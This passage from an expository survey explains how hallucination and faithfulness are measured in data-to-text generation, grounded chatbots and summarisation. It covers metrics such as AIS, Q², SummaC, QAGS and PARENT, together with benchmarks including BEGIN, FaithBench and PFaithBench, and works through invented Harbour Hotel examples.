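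### Why short graphs are easier than long records

Models do much better on WebNLG, a dataset of nearly 40,000 small graphs paired with human-written descriptions. Each graph is a set of facts called triples, each with a subject, a relation and a value. For example, (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810) become "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland."

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, asked six language-processing experts to check descriptions of 100 WebNLG graphs. The experts found facts unsupported by the data in 40% of the texts by BART, an older model trained on the dataset, and in 5% of those by Llama 3.3 70B, which generated its texts from a prompt. Minor errors, such as misspelt names, appeared in 22% of BART's texts and 7% of Llama's.

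The format avoids several of the difficulties of long records. Every triple names its own subject, so the model doesn't have to trace a number back to a row and a column. The model should express all the facts, so it doesn't have to select among them, and it rarely has to calculate anything. If the Harbour Hotel's record were a graph, it would normally have no WiFi triple, rather than an empty label for the model to interpret. The human-written texts also match their graphs closely, so models trained on them are less likely to learn to add facts.

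Familiarity with the subjects could also explain the good results, since WebNLG draws its facts from DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia. Lango and Dušek's tests on three newer sets of graphs suggest that familiarity isn't necessary for good results. An LLM judge found additions in 2.7% of Llama's texts about real facts and 1.8% of its texts about fictional entities. The rate rose to 20.9% when the graphs described real entities with their names swapped.

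When the data conflicted with its training, Llama probably added facts it had learned or corrected false ones. The size of the rise is uncertain because the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, and the same learned facts may have caused it to make errors. Lango and Dušek tested ordinary computer programs on the same graphs, and the rate for one of them rose from 3.4% to 6.9%. That program used fixed rules and had no learned facts to add, so at least some of the apparent additions may have been the judge's mistakes.

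## How is a chatbot's reply checked against its document?

Almost every sentence in a description of a table makes a claim that a reader can check against the data, but a chatbot's reply may also contain a greeting, an opinion, a question for the user or a fact from earlier in the conversation. Researchers must decide which of these need support from the document before they can measure hallucination, and they have made different choices.

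### Which parts of a reply need support?

Under the strict view, everything the chatbot tells the user has to come from the document. Dziri and colleagues took this view in their audit of human conversations, counting unsupported opinions and feelings as hallucinations. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) argues that because the chatbot's purpose is to inform the user, it may not share anything subjective, including invented traits such as "I love dogs, too!" The rule also means that annotators don't have to separate facts from opinions.

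Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, argue that agreement with outside knowledge is mostly irrelevant for opinions, questions and chit-chat. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, point out that replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were meant to be engaging as well as informative. Workers who added their own thoughts were therefore doing the task as intended.

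In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), annotators ignored an opinion if the rest of the reply contained supported information, but marked a reply that was purely opinion as a hallucination. "What a lovely hotel" would be a hallucination on its own but acceptable before a supported fact such as "It has 40 rooms." This inconsistency is odd, but the rule stops a chatbot from passing without ever using its document.

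A check should probably treat opinions and invented experiences differently. A chatbot that calls moderate prices "good value" misleads few users, unlike one that claims to have stayed at the hotel.

A reply may also use facts from earlier turns that aren't in the document. If a user mentions travelling with a dog, for example, the document can't support the chatbot's reference to the dog. Dziri and colleagues compared replies only with the document snippet, but Katsis and colleagues also accept support from earlier turns. An automatic judge in *HalluDial* (2024) is also prompted to look for information that neither the supplied knowledge nor the conversation can verify.

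### Attributable to Identified Sources

Rashkin and colleagues developed a procedure called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) for deciding whether a source supports a statement. They put "According to the source" in front of the statement and ask whether an ordinary reader would agree with the resulting sentence.

Many replies don't make sense on their own, so we can't apply the test to them directly. Nobody can check "It has 40 rooms" without knowing what "it" is. Rashkin and colleagues therefore define an explicature as a paraphrase that keeps a sentence's meaning but can be understood without the conversation. If the user has asked about the Harbour Hotel, the explicature is "The Harbour Hotel has 40 rooms."

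A sentence *s* in a conversation *c* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies *P* along with *s*.
2. The meaning of *s* is clear in the context of *c*.
3. The explicature of *s* is a statement, not a question or a command.
4. A reader would agree that "According to *P*, [the explicature]" is correct.

Annotators judge the reply in two steps, without having to write out the paraphrase. They first see the conversation and the reply, without the source, and say whether all the information in the reply is clear. If it is, they see the source and say whether it fully supports the reply. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because people tend to forgive an unclear reply when the source lets them fill in what is missing. One unsupported detail fails the whole reply, so "I stayed there last year and loved it. It has 40 rooms" is not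 attributable even if the source confirms the number of rooms.

Earlier turns help annotators understand a reply but don't count as evidence for it. In one conversation about The Verve, a model answered a question about the band's other albums by repeating part of an earlier answer. All five annotators judged the reply not attributable, because the passage supplied for that question did not support it.

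The results suggest that AIS detects whether a model has used its source. On QReCC, a set of conversational questions, about 87% of the clear replies passed when the model had been trained with the document and could see it. Without the document, 22–25% passed. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 15.6% of the human replies passed. Rashkin and colleagues had tried to avoid small talk by choosing replies to messages containing a question mark, but many of the workers still answered with something about themselves.

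Annotators agreed well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Wizard of Wikipedia and 0.76 for QReCC. Their agreement with two of the researchers, who judged 50 QReCC replies, was only 0.54. Most of these disagreements were about names. One reply said John Mayer had created a charity fund, while the document's sentence about the fund called its founder only "Mayer". The annotators accepted the reply as attributable, but the researchers did not.

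AIS does not measure whether a reply answers the question. One user asked when the British Invasion in music happened, and the model listed the movement's leading bands. The reply passed because the document supported the list.

### Labels for vague and unhelpful replies

BEGIN, a benchmark of chatbot replies labelled by people, has categories for fully attributable and not attributable replies, and adds a "generic" category for replies that contain nothing specific. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) report that they had tried to separate contradictions, other unsupported claims and off-topic replies, but found the boundaries too hard to define.

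The audit of human conversations used a version with five labels. The examples below are invented replies to the question "When did the Harbour Hotel open?" The document reads, "The Harbour Hotel opened in 2012. It has 40 rooms and moderate prices."

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The document supports the whole reply | "It opened in 2012." |
| Hallucination | The document does not support the reply | "I stayed there last year." |
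| Partial hallucination | The document supports only part of it | "It opened in 2012, near the station." |
| Generic | The reply is vague and gives no facts | "I'm not sure about that." |
| Uncooperative | The document supports the reply, but it doesn't fit the conversation | "It has 40 rooms." |

Generic replies have their own label because admitting ignorance is better than inventing a fact. But the hallucination rate is not enough on its own to judge a chatbot, because one that answered every question with "Sounds good" would have a rate of zero.

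A chatbot can also get a low hallucination rate by copying from its document without responding to the user, which the uncooperative label is able to capture. CTRL, a model in the audit that was built to stay close to its document, hallucinated in 36.0% of its Wizard of Wikipedia replies, a much lower rate than the human workers'. But another 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because it copied large parts of the snippet regardless of what the user had said.

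The BEGIN benchmark contains about 12,000 replies by four models. Three annotators labelled each reply, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.7. With BEGIN, researchers could test automatic measures on far more replies than before.

### Counting shared words

The simplest automatic measure is word overlap. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, introduced a version called Knowledge-F1. It compares a chatbot's reply with the passage that a person used when replying to the same message. The formula combines precision (*P*), the share of the reply's words that also occur in the passage, with recall (*R*), the share of the passage's words that also occur in the reply:

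Knowledge-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The reply "I stayed there last year and loved it. It has 40 rooms" has 12 words, and the Harbour Hotel document has 13. They share five: "and", "it", "has", "40" and "rooms". The second "it" in the reply doesn't count because the document has only one. Precision is therefore 5/12, recall is 5/13, and Knowledge-F1 is 0.40. The next table gives the scores of some other replies.

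| Reply | Does the document support it? | Shared words | Knowledge-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document, word for word | Yes | 13 | 1.00 |
| "The Harbour Hotel opened in 2010. It has 40 rooms and moderate prices." | Not the year | 12 | 0.92 |
| "There are forty bedrooms, at mid-range rates." | Yes | 0 | 0.00 |
| "I'm not sure about that." | It makes no claim about the hotel | 0 | 0.00 |

A measure of word overlap with the document can give 92 out of 100 to a reply with the wrong year and 0 to a fair paraphrase. Copying the passage always gives a perfect score, but people don't write like that. The human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia scored 35.9, and those in CMU-DoG only 5.2.

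Knowledge-F1 can still be useful for comparing systems. On unfamiliar Wizard of Wikipedia topics, a model without search scored 15.0, and human raters found factual errors in 68.2% of its replies. The system with the fewest errors, which used search, scored 27.8 and had errors in 7.9% of its replies. The raters judged factuality, though, so this is only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

Dziri and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested word overlap and several more elaborate measures on the BEGIN replies. On every measure, unsupported replies that copied long stretches of the document scored higher on average than supported replies in the model's own words. Measures of similarity in wording or meaning also tended to rank generic replies below unsupported ones, although generic replies do less harm.

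### Asking questions about the reply

Honovich and colleagues designed Q² to compare facts instead of words. It uses one model to write questions and another to answer them:

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, such as "40 rooms".
2. The first model writes a question with that phrase as its answer, such as "How many rooms does it have?"
3. The second model answers the question from the reply. If it doesn't give the marked phrase, Q² discards the question. Q² also discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject and questions containing "my" or "your".
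4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the document, or reports that the document has no answer.
5. Each pair of answers gets a score. Identical answers score 1, and a missing answer scores 0. If the wording differs, an entailment model compares them, giving 1 if the document's answer supports the reply's and 0 if it contradicts it. In unclear cases, the score is their word overlap.
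6. The reply's score is the average over all its questions.

This method can match "LA" with "Los Angeles", and should also match "forty bedrooms" with "40 rooms". In the BEGIN tests, Q² was the only measure that clearly separated supported from unsupported replies when the model had used its own words.

However, averaging can hide an error. For the reply with the wrong opening year, a question about the year would score 0, but one about the rooms and one about the prices would each score 1. The average would be 0.67, and Honovich and colleagues counted any reply above 0.5 as consistent, so this reply would pass.

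The rule about "I" and "you" means that Q² applies the tolerant view. For the reply about staying at the Harbour Hotel, probably only the question about the rooms would remain, so the reply could get a perfect score. But the rule misses some small talk. When a chatbot said that purple was its favourite colour and lay between red and blue, Q² generated the question "What is purple?" The expected answer was "my favorite color", which wasn't in the document, so the reply lost marks even though it was faithful.

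Q² correctly classified 77.3% of 600 replies, half of them consistent with the source, compared with 65.3% for an entailment model that compared the whole reply with the document. The task was easier than normal use because the researchers had left out consistent replies that were only small talk. In a random sample, about 20% of replies produced no usable question, so Q² used the entailment model for them instead.

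Q² is much better at ranking chatbots than at judging single replies. Honovich and colleagues simulated chatbots that gave inconsistent replies 5% to 25% of the time, and the correlation between Q² and the true order was 0.98, compared with 0.88 for word overlap. For individual Topical-Chat replies, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.46, though the raters judged how well a reply used its knowledge, which is not quite the same as faithfulness.

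Long documents made all the measures in the BEGIN tests less reliable. The measures worked best on the short snippets in Wizard of Wikipedia. On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, where the documents averaged over 200 words, supported replies scored almost the same as unsupported ones. Current systems often give the model far more text. Katsis and colleagues, for example, gave their models up to five passages of up to 512 tokens each.

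### A classifier trained on corrected replies

Another approach is to train a classifier on supported and unsupported replies. Dziri and colleagues trained one, FaithCritic, on data they had collected for *FaithDial*, in which workers rewrote unsupported replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. The data consisted of about 14,000 original replies that workers had labelled as hallucinations and 20,000 supported replies, including the rewritten ones. Given a document and a reply, FaithCritic predicts whether the reply is faithful to the document.

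FaithCritic was right about 86.5% of the replies in its own test set and 71.6% of those in BEGIN. A general entailment model scored 81.6% and 61.1%, so training on conversations helped. But FaithCritic did much worse at estimating how often newer chatbots hallucinated. The table compares automatic measures with human judgements for three versions of T5, the last of which had extra training to tell faithful replies from altered ones.

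| Version of T5 | Hallucinations found by people | Hallucinations found by FaithCritic | Q² score | Word overlap with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 46.5% | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| Trained on FaithDial | 23.2% | 4.3% | 79.5 | 59.2 |
| Trained on FaithDial, with extra training | 19.9% | 1.4% | 80.9 | 55.8 |

FaithCritic ranked the models correctly but missed most of the remaining hallucinations in the two better ones. It may have partly learned to recognise the style of the workers who rewrote the replies, which models trained on FaithDial would also have learned. Q² rose by less than six points while the human count of hallucinations fell by more than half. Dziri and colleagues suggest that Q² is poor at detecting partial hallucinations, as one would expect from averaging. Word overlap fell as faithfulness improved, because the more faithful models copied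 less.

### Judges that give credit for "I don't know"

Many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to assess another model's output. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 105 automatic methods, 77.1% of which were designed for large language models. An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase and take the conversation into account, but its scores still need checking against human scores. Katsis and colleagues found that several automatic measures tracked human scores, but many did not.

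A judge that only looks for unsupported claims will pass a chatbot that refuses every question. The right score for "I don't know" depends on whether the document contains the answer. For FaithDial, three people judged whether replies to 200 unanswerable questions were appropriate, and they agreed closely (an alpha of 0.9). Katsis and colleagues instead labelled each message in advance as answerable, partly answerable, unanswerable or conversational (such as "Thank you").

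A program can use such labels to adjust the judge's score, as Rosenthal and colleagues did for their harder conversations. A separate check first decides whether the reply amounts to "I don't know", and the score then depends on the type of question.

| | The chatbot answers | The chatbot says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain the answer | The judge's usual score | 0 |
| The documents don't contain the answer | 0 | 1 |

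If no document mentions WiFi, the reply "Yes, WiFi is free" scores zero and "The documents don't mention WiFi" gets full marks. This corrects the bias towards bland replies, but it depends on recognising refusals. A plain "I don't know" is easier to recognise than a reply that admits the documents don't mention WiFi and then guesses. Judges also make mistakes about whether a refusal is justified, as in the Korean finance study.

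Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, test answering and refusing together. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, asks each question twice. One text contains the answer, and the other is nearly identical but lacks the key information. They calculate three error rates:

- **Over-answering:** the share of questions the model answers when the text lacks the answer.
- **Over-abstention:** the share it declines when the text contains the answer.
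- **Leakage:** the share it answers correctly when the text lacks the answer, which suggests that it used parametric knowledge.

Leakage is part of over-answering, because a correct answer that the text doesn't support is still unfaithful.

Pairing the texts prevents a model from scoring well by always answering or always refusing. It also keeps the difficulty of the question constant, so a change in behaviour must come from the text. But the questions stand alone, so the benchmark doesn't test small talk or messages that depend on earlier turns.

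Most of the 39 models that Zhang and colleagues tested answered too readily. The table gives the average results for four of them. The last column is the share of questions that the model answered when given the complete text and declined when given the incomplete one.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Right decision both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.7% |
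| Qwen3.6 27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 41.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% |

Qwen3.6 with reasoning and Olmo 3 were right equally often about whether to answer a question, but they made opposite errors. Qwen3.6 usually answered even when it lacked the evidence, while Olmo 3 declined nearly half the questions it had the evidence to answer. Olmo 3 would rank best of the four on a test that counted only unsupported answers.

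## How are summaries and data descriptions checked against their sources?

Summaries and data descriptions can be difficult to compare with their sources, even though small talk is rarely a problem in them. One sentence of a summary may condense several sentences of an article, and a table has no sentences to compare a description with.

### Why overlap with a reference summary misses hallucinations

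For years, researchers scored summaries mainly with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words a summary shares with a reference text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Both combine precision and recall in the same way as Knowledge-F1, but neither compares the summary with its source.

Suppose a person summarises the Harbour Hotel document as "The Harbour Hotel opened in 2012 and has 40 rooms." The table shows how two other summaries score against this reference text.

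| Summary | Does the document support it? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Harbour Hotel opened in 2010 and has 40 rooms." | Not the year | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| "It is a moderately priced hotel with 40 rooms." | Yes | 0.32 | 0.12 |

As with Knowledge-F1, the unfaithful summary scores much higher because only one of its words is wrong. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) points out that adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses the meaning but hardly affects the overlap.

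Reference texts can also contain hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues found them in about three-quarters of the journalists' XSum summaries. A system that guesses the same unsupported detail as the journalist gets a higher score for it.

Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each sentence of 474 model-written summaries agreed with its source article. ROUGE-2 correlated only weakly with these judgements, at 0.18 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.09 for XSum.

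### Comparing sentences with an entailment model

An entailment model can compare a summary with its source article, but early attempts failed. One model classified only 52% of summaries correctly, barely better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to researchers giving whole articles to models trained mostly on pairs of single sentences.

In one example from the SummaC paper, the article has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of which the article does not support. A model given both full texts estimated a 0.91 probability that the article supported the summary. SummaC instead compares each sentence of the article with each sentence of the summary. The table shows the probability of support for each pair.

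| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest probability in each column, since one supporting sentence is enough, and averages the results. Here the highest values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without its last sentence it would score 0.985. A second version uses all the probabilities in a column, so a single wrong value affects it less. It sorts the probabilities into 50 bands and applies weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples.

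Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six datasets of summaries that people had checked. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of consistent summaries a checker accepts and the percentage of inconsistent ones it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The second version scored 74.4%, the simpler one 72.1%, and an entailment model given whole articles 61.3%. On XSum summaries, the best score was only 66.4%.

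Splitting the texts into sentences matters less with a better entailment model. With a model trained on one general dataset, comparing sentences instead of whole texts raised the simpler version's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on a second dataset, the score was 72.1% either way.

Splitting the document into sentences also causes mistakes. "The Harbour Hotel, which opened in 2012, has 40 rooms" is faithful, but it combines two sentences of the document, and neither supports all of it. Comparing each summary sentence with two neighbouring article sentences at a time raised the best score only slightly, to 74.7%.

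### Asking questions about the summary

Wang and colleagues' measure, QAGS, works much like the later Q² measure for chatbots. QAGS uses questions about the summary and answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from the article. It compares each pair of answers by word overlap alone and averages the results over 20 questions.

One article reported that Joel Moon scored his first try of the season in a rugby match. The summary credited Kevin Sinfield instead, so the two texts gave different answers to the question "Who scored their first try of the season?" The mismatch lowers the summary's score and shows a reader where the error is.

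*QuestEval* (2021) describes a check that also works in the other direction, asking questions about the article and answering them from the summary to test whether the summary covers the important content. Many of these questions have no answer in a short summary, so the answering model must be able to return "unanswerable" instead of picking the nearest phrase.

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with the human judgements, compared with 0.30 for the best overlap measure. On XSum the correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the best overlap measure. To test QAGS on XSum, Wang and colleagues had to put the journalist's summary back at the top of each article, because facts such as people's first names often appeared nowhere else. The crowdworkers also agreed less with each other about XSum (an alpha of 0.34, compared with 0.51), which limits how well any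 measure could match their judgements.

Early studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether entailment-based or question-based checks worked better. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *QAFactEval* that the performance of a question-based check depends heavily on how it is built, especially on how it writes questions and decides whether they have an answer. Their improved version beat earlier question-based checks by an average of 14% on the SummaC datasets, and beat the best entailment check. Combining the two methods worked better still, so they evidently catch some different errors.

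Question-based checks are slow. On the same hardware, two earlier ones processed 23 and 34 articles a minute, while SummaC processed about 430.

### Splitting a summary into claims

A sentence can contain several claims, of which only one is wrong. For example, "The Harbour Hotel, which opened in 2010, has 40 moderately priced rooms" makes three claims:

- The Harbour Hotel opened in 2010.
- The Harbour Hotel has 40 rooms.
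- The Harbour Hotel's rooms are moderately priced.

A language model can split the text into claims, and an entailment model or LLM judge then compares each claim with the source. Here it should find that the source contradicts the first claim and supports the other two. Tao and colleagues used this method to measure how much of an answer came from the supplied text. Splitting also makes sentences that combine information easier to check, since each claim usually needs only one piece of evidence.

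However, splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning. "The guest said the hotel had charged them twice" might become "The hotel charged the guest twice", a viewpoint distortion that presents the guest's account as fact. "Guest numbers fell in August because of the weather" might become one claim about guest numbers and another about the weather, and neither would include the unsupported claim that the weather caused the fall.

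The score also depends on how finely the model divides the text. If it treated the number of rooms and their price as one claim, the share of supported claims in the example would fall from two-thirds to a half, although the summary would be the same.

### Summaries on which the detectors disagree

A checker's average score over ordinary summaries can hide how badly it handles difficult ones. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for summaries on which popular hallucination detectors disagreed. They ran five detectors, including GPT-4o as an LLM judge, on ten language models' summaries of the same passages. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed badly formatted passages, 660 summaries remained.

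Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported words and labelled each marking. "Unwanted" meant a clear hallucination that a reader would not welcome, "benign" meant a clear hallucination that general knowledge or common sense supports, and "questionable" meant that people might reasonably disagree.

When the annotators first worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for telling faithful summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but only 0.58 when questionable cases were counted as a third category.

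The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. GPT-4o scored 56.3%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.9%, worse than guessing. Scores were low partly because the summaries were selected for disagreement among five detectors, so some of those detectors had to be wrong about each summary. But seven detectors not used in the selection scored between 49.0% and 57.7%, so the summaries seem to be hard for detectors in general. This evidence is slightly weaker because some of the seven were closely related to the five used in the selection.

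The scoring rule may also have lowered the detectors' results. Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted and questionable content as hallucination when they tested the detectors. In about 10% of the summaries, the worst problem was a benign hallucination, and a detector that flagged one of these summaries was marked wrong even though the source did not support the content.

The models in that test date from 2024 or earlier, but later studies also found weaknesses. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compares the exact words that people and language models marked as errors in the same summaries, using F1, which is 1 when two sets of markings are identical. Two groups of people scored only 0.34 when compared with each other. Compared with the first group, GPT-4o scored 0.19 and Gemma 3 0.16. GPT-4o marked 258 errors, Gemma 3 marked 85, and the two groups of people marked 176 and 154.

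In 2026, Ramnath and colleagues found that LLM judges did only moderately well at detecting errors in their conversation summaries. The judges found hallucinations more reliably when the prompt defined the error types. Checking is easier when the judge knows which claim to look for. Zahraei and colleagues' judge agreed closely with people, but it only had to decide how one known claim was treated in a one-sentence summary. Researchers have also built detectors, such as FaithJudge, FaithLens and LettuceDetect, for use on several tasks.

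### Turning a description back into data

An entailment model trained on sentences can't take a table as input, so the checker first has to put the data and the description into the same form. One option is to extract facts from the description and look them up in the table.

Wiseman and colleagues used this method to check their basketball reports. Their program finds pairs of names and numbers in a sentence and predicts how the two items in each pair are related. Applied to hotel data, it would turn "The hotel had 840 guests in August" into the fact (August, guests, 840). The record gives 790 for August, so the fact is wrong. *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation* (2019) defines relation-generation precision as the share of extracted facts that also appear in the table. Another score, content selection, compares the extracted facts with those in the reference text.

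The program needs no hand-labelled examples because it learns from existing pairs of tables and reports, with labels that come from matching names and numbers in a report to entries in its table. It was over 90% accurate on new reports but found only about 60% of the facts it should have. A false statement that the program fails to extract has no effect on the score.

### Giving credit for facts in the table

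Another option is to compare the words of the description with those in the table. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) introduced PARENT, a metric that uses both the table and a reference text. It relies mainly on *w*(*g*), the share of the words in a sequence *g* that occur anywhere in the table, including its field names.

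Entailed precision measures how much of the output has support:

*E*ₚ = Σ *c*(*g*) [*r*(*g*) + (1 − *r*(*g*)) *w*(*g*)] / Σ *c*(*g*)

The sums cover every sequence *g* in the output, where *c*(*g*) is the number of times *g* occurs and *r*(*g*) is the share of those occurrences that match the reference text. A sequence in the reference text gets full credit, and any other sequence gets credit according to how many of its words are in the table.

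Entailed recall measures how much the output includes. The part that uses the reference text is:

*E*ᵣ(reference) = Σ *m*(*g*) *w*(*g*) / Σ *n*(*g*) *w*(*g*)

These sums cover the sequences in the reference text, where *n*(*g*) is the number of times each occurs and *m*(*g*) is how many of those the output matches. Words that are missing from the table have a *w* of zero, so the output loses nothing by leaving them out. PARENT combines this with recall against the table, *E*ᵣ(table), which is the average share of each table value that the output repeats:

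*E*ᵣ = *E*ᵣ(reference)^(1−λ) × *E*ᵣ(table)^λ

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the table counts. PARENT calculates precision and reference recall for sequences of one to four words and takes the geometric average of each. The final score is 2*E*ₚ*E*ᵣ / (*E*ₚ + *E*ᵣ).

In one example from Dhingra and colleagues, a table about the drummer Michael Dahlquist gives his birthplace as Seattle, Washington, but doesn't mention his band. The reference text calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. The table below compares PARENT with ROUGE and BLEU, an overlap measure from machine translation.

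| Description of Dahlquist | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| A drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU and ROUGE treat "Washington" as a mistake because it is not in the reference text. PARENT gives it full credit because the source supports it (*r* = 0, *w* = 1). "Grateful" is in neither text, so PARENT gives it no credit. Of the three measures, only PARENT ranks the best description first and the false one last.

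Crowdworkers then compared pairs of descriptions of 1,100 WikiBio tables, choosing the better one for naturalness, faithfulness and the information included. The next table shows how closely each measure matched their overall ranking of the systems.

| Measure | Correlation across four types of system | Correlation across 13 versions of one system |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
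| Fact extraction | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| PARENT | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A developer who used ROUGE to choose among the 13 versions would tend to pick one that people liked less. PARENT is much better for choosing among versions, but it is unreliable for judging single descriptions. Given two descriptions, PARENT gave the higher score to the one people preferred only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU.

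PARENT can also give credit for hallucinations. In the Harbour Hotel record, the two-word sequence "no WiFi" gets half credit because "WiFi" is a field name, even though that field is blank. A description that gives July's guest numbers for August can get credit too, because all its words are in the table.

An unsupported phrase that matches the reference text gets full credit. Dhingra and colleagues consider such matches unlikely, a reasonable assumption for a band's name but less so for a stock phrase such as "near the station". PARENT-T, described in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020), avoids this problem by comparing the output only with the table.

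### Checking entailment in both directions

A third option is to turn the data into sentences. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner wrote a short template for each type of fact, such as "[name] is located in the [area]". An entailment model then checks the description in two directions:

1. To find omissions, it decides whether the description entails each fact, one at a time.
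2. To find hallucinations, it decides whether all the facts together entail the description.

The Harbour Hotel record has three filled fields, which templates would turn into "The Harbour Hotel opened in 2012", "The Harbour Hotel has 40 rooms" and "The Harbour Hotel has moderate prices". Suppose a system writes, "The Harbour Hotel has 40 moderately priced rooms and no WiFi." A reliable entailment model would give these answers:

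| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description entail "The Harbour Hotel opened in 2012"? | No | Omission |
| Does it entail "The Harbour Hotel has 40 rooms"? | Yes | Passed |
| Does it entail "The Harbour Hotel has moderate prices"? | Yes | Passed |
| Do the three facts together entail the description? | No | Hallucination |

The check identifies the missing fact but not the unsupported words, because its last step treats the description as a single unit. Splitting the description into claims would show that "no WiFi" is unsupported. If the description had said "opened in 2010", the check would report both an omission and a hallucination, because the description would omit the correct year and give a wrong one.

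Someone has to decide how to handle the blank field before the check begins. The example leaves it out. If a programmer instead wrote a template that turned a blank WiFi field into "The Harbour Hotel has no WiFi", the check would accept descriptions that made this hallucinated claim and report an omission in those that didn't mention WiFi.

Dušek and Kasner tested the entailment check on restaurant descriptions from the E2E competition. They compared its results with those of a script written specifically for that dataset, classifying each text as having an omission, a hallucination, both or neither. The two agreed in 91.1% of cases, but only 84.6% when the check used one all-purpose template ("The [field] of [name] is [value]"). Dušek and Kasner inspected 100 disagreements and judged the check right in 45 of them, so its true accuracy was probably higher than the agreement rates.

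The method was less accurate when wording varied more. In samples that experts had checked, it was correct for 97.8% of texts by the TGen system but only 60.0% of texts by people. For example, it rejected "cheap" as a description of prices below £20 and accepted the odd phrase "high restaurant" for one with high prices. Current language models also vary their wording more than TGen did, so the method's accuracy on their texts is probably below 97.8%.

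### Marking every error by hand

These methods can miss errors, so researchers need careful human annotation to test them against. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, developed a procedure for long texts such as sports reports. Three people who know the sport read each report, mark every error and write a correction. They sort the errors into six categories:

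- a wrong number
- a wrong name, including places and days of the week
- another wrong word, such as "strong" for a first half in which the team was behind
- a phrase that misleads because of its context
- a statement that nobody can check, or only with great effort
- anything else

The researchers then combine the three sets of markings by majority vote. Some sentences can be corrected in several ways. If a report gives one player another player's 30 points and six rebounds, an annotator could correct both numbers or just the name. Annotators must choose the correction that involves the fewest errors, so here they would correct the name.

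To qualify as annotators, candidates had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a practice text. Of the 18 who started it, ten made no real attempt and only three went on to do the work. Annotating a 300-word report cost about $30 in payments and fees and took 30 minutes of a researcher's time.

Annotators found 418 errors in 21 basketball reports by three neural systems, or about 20 per report. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 were wrong names and 80 were other wrong words. The annotators agreed well on the type of error (a kappa of 0.79), although agreement was measured after the researchers had corrected markings that broke the annotation rules.

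The procedure counts errors about the real game, including those that only outside records reveal. If a system invents the next opponent and happens to be right, Thomson and Reiter do not count an error. They argue that this is closer to what readers want, and it spares annotators from checking whether each fact they know is also in the data. The procedure therefore measures factuality more than faithfulness, and would accept "No WiFi" if the Harbour Hotel really had none.

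They used the markings to test relation-generation precision. An extended version of the fact-extraction program found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it could not detect other kinds of error. For example, it missed false half-time scores because the tables gave points only for each quarter. One system had a reported relation-generation precision above 90%, yet its reports averaged 15 errors each. A high score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a report is accurate.

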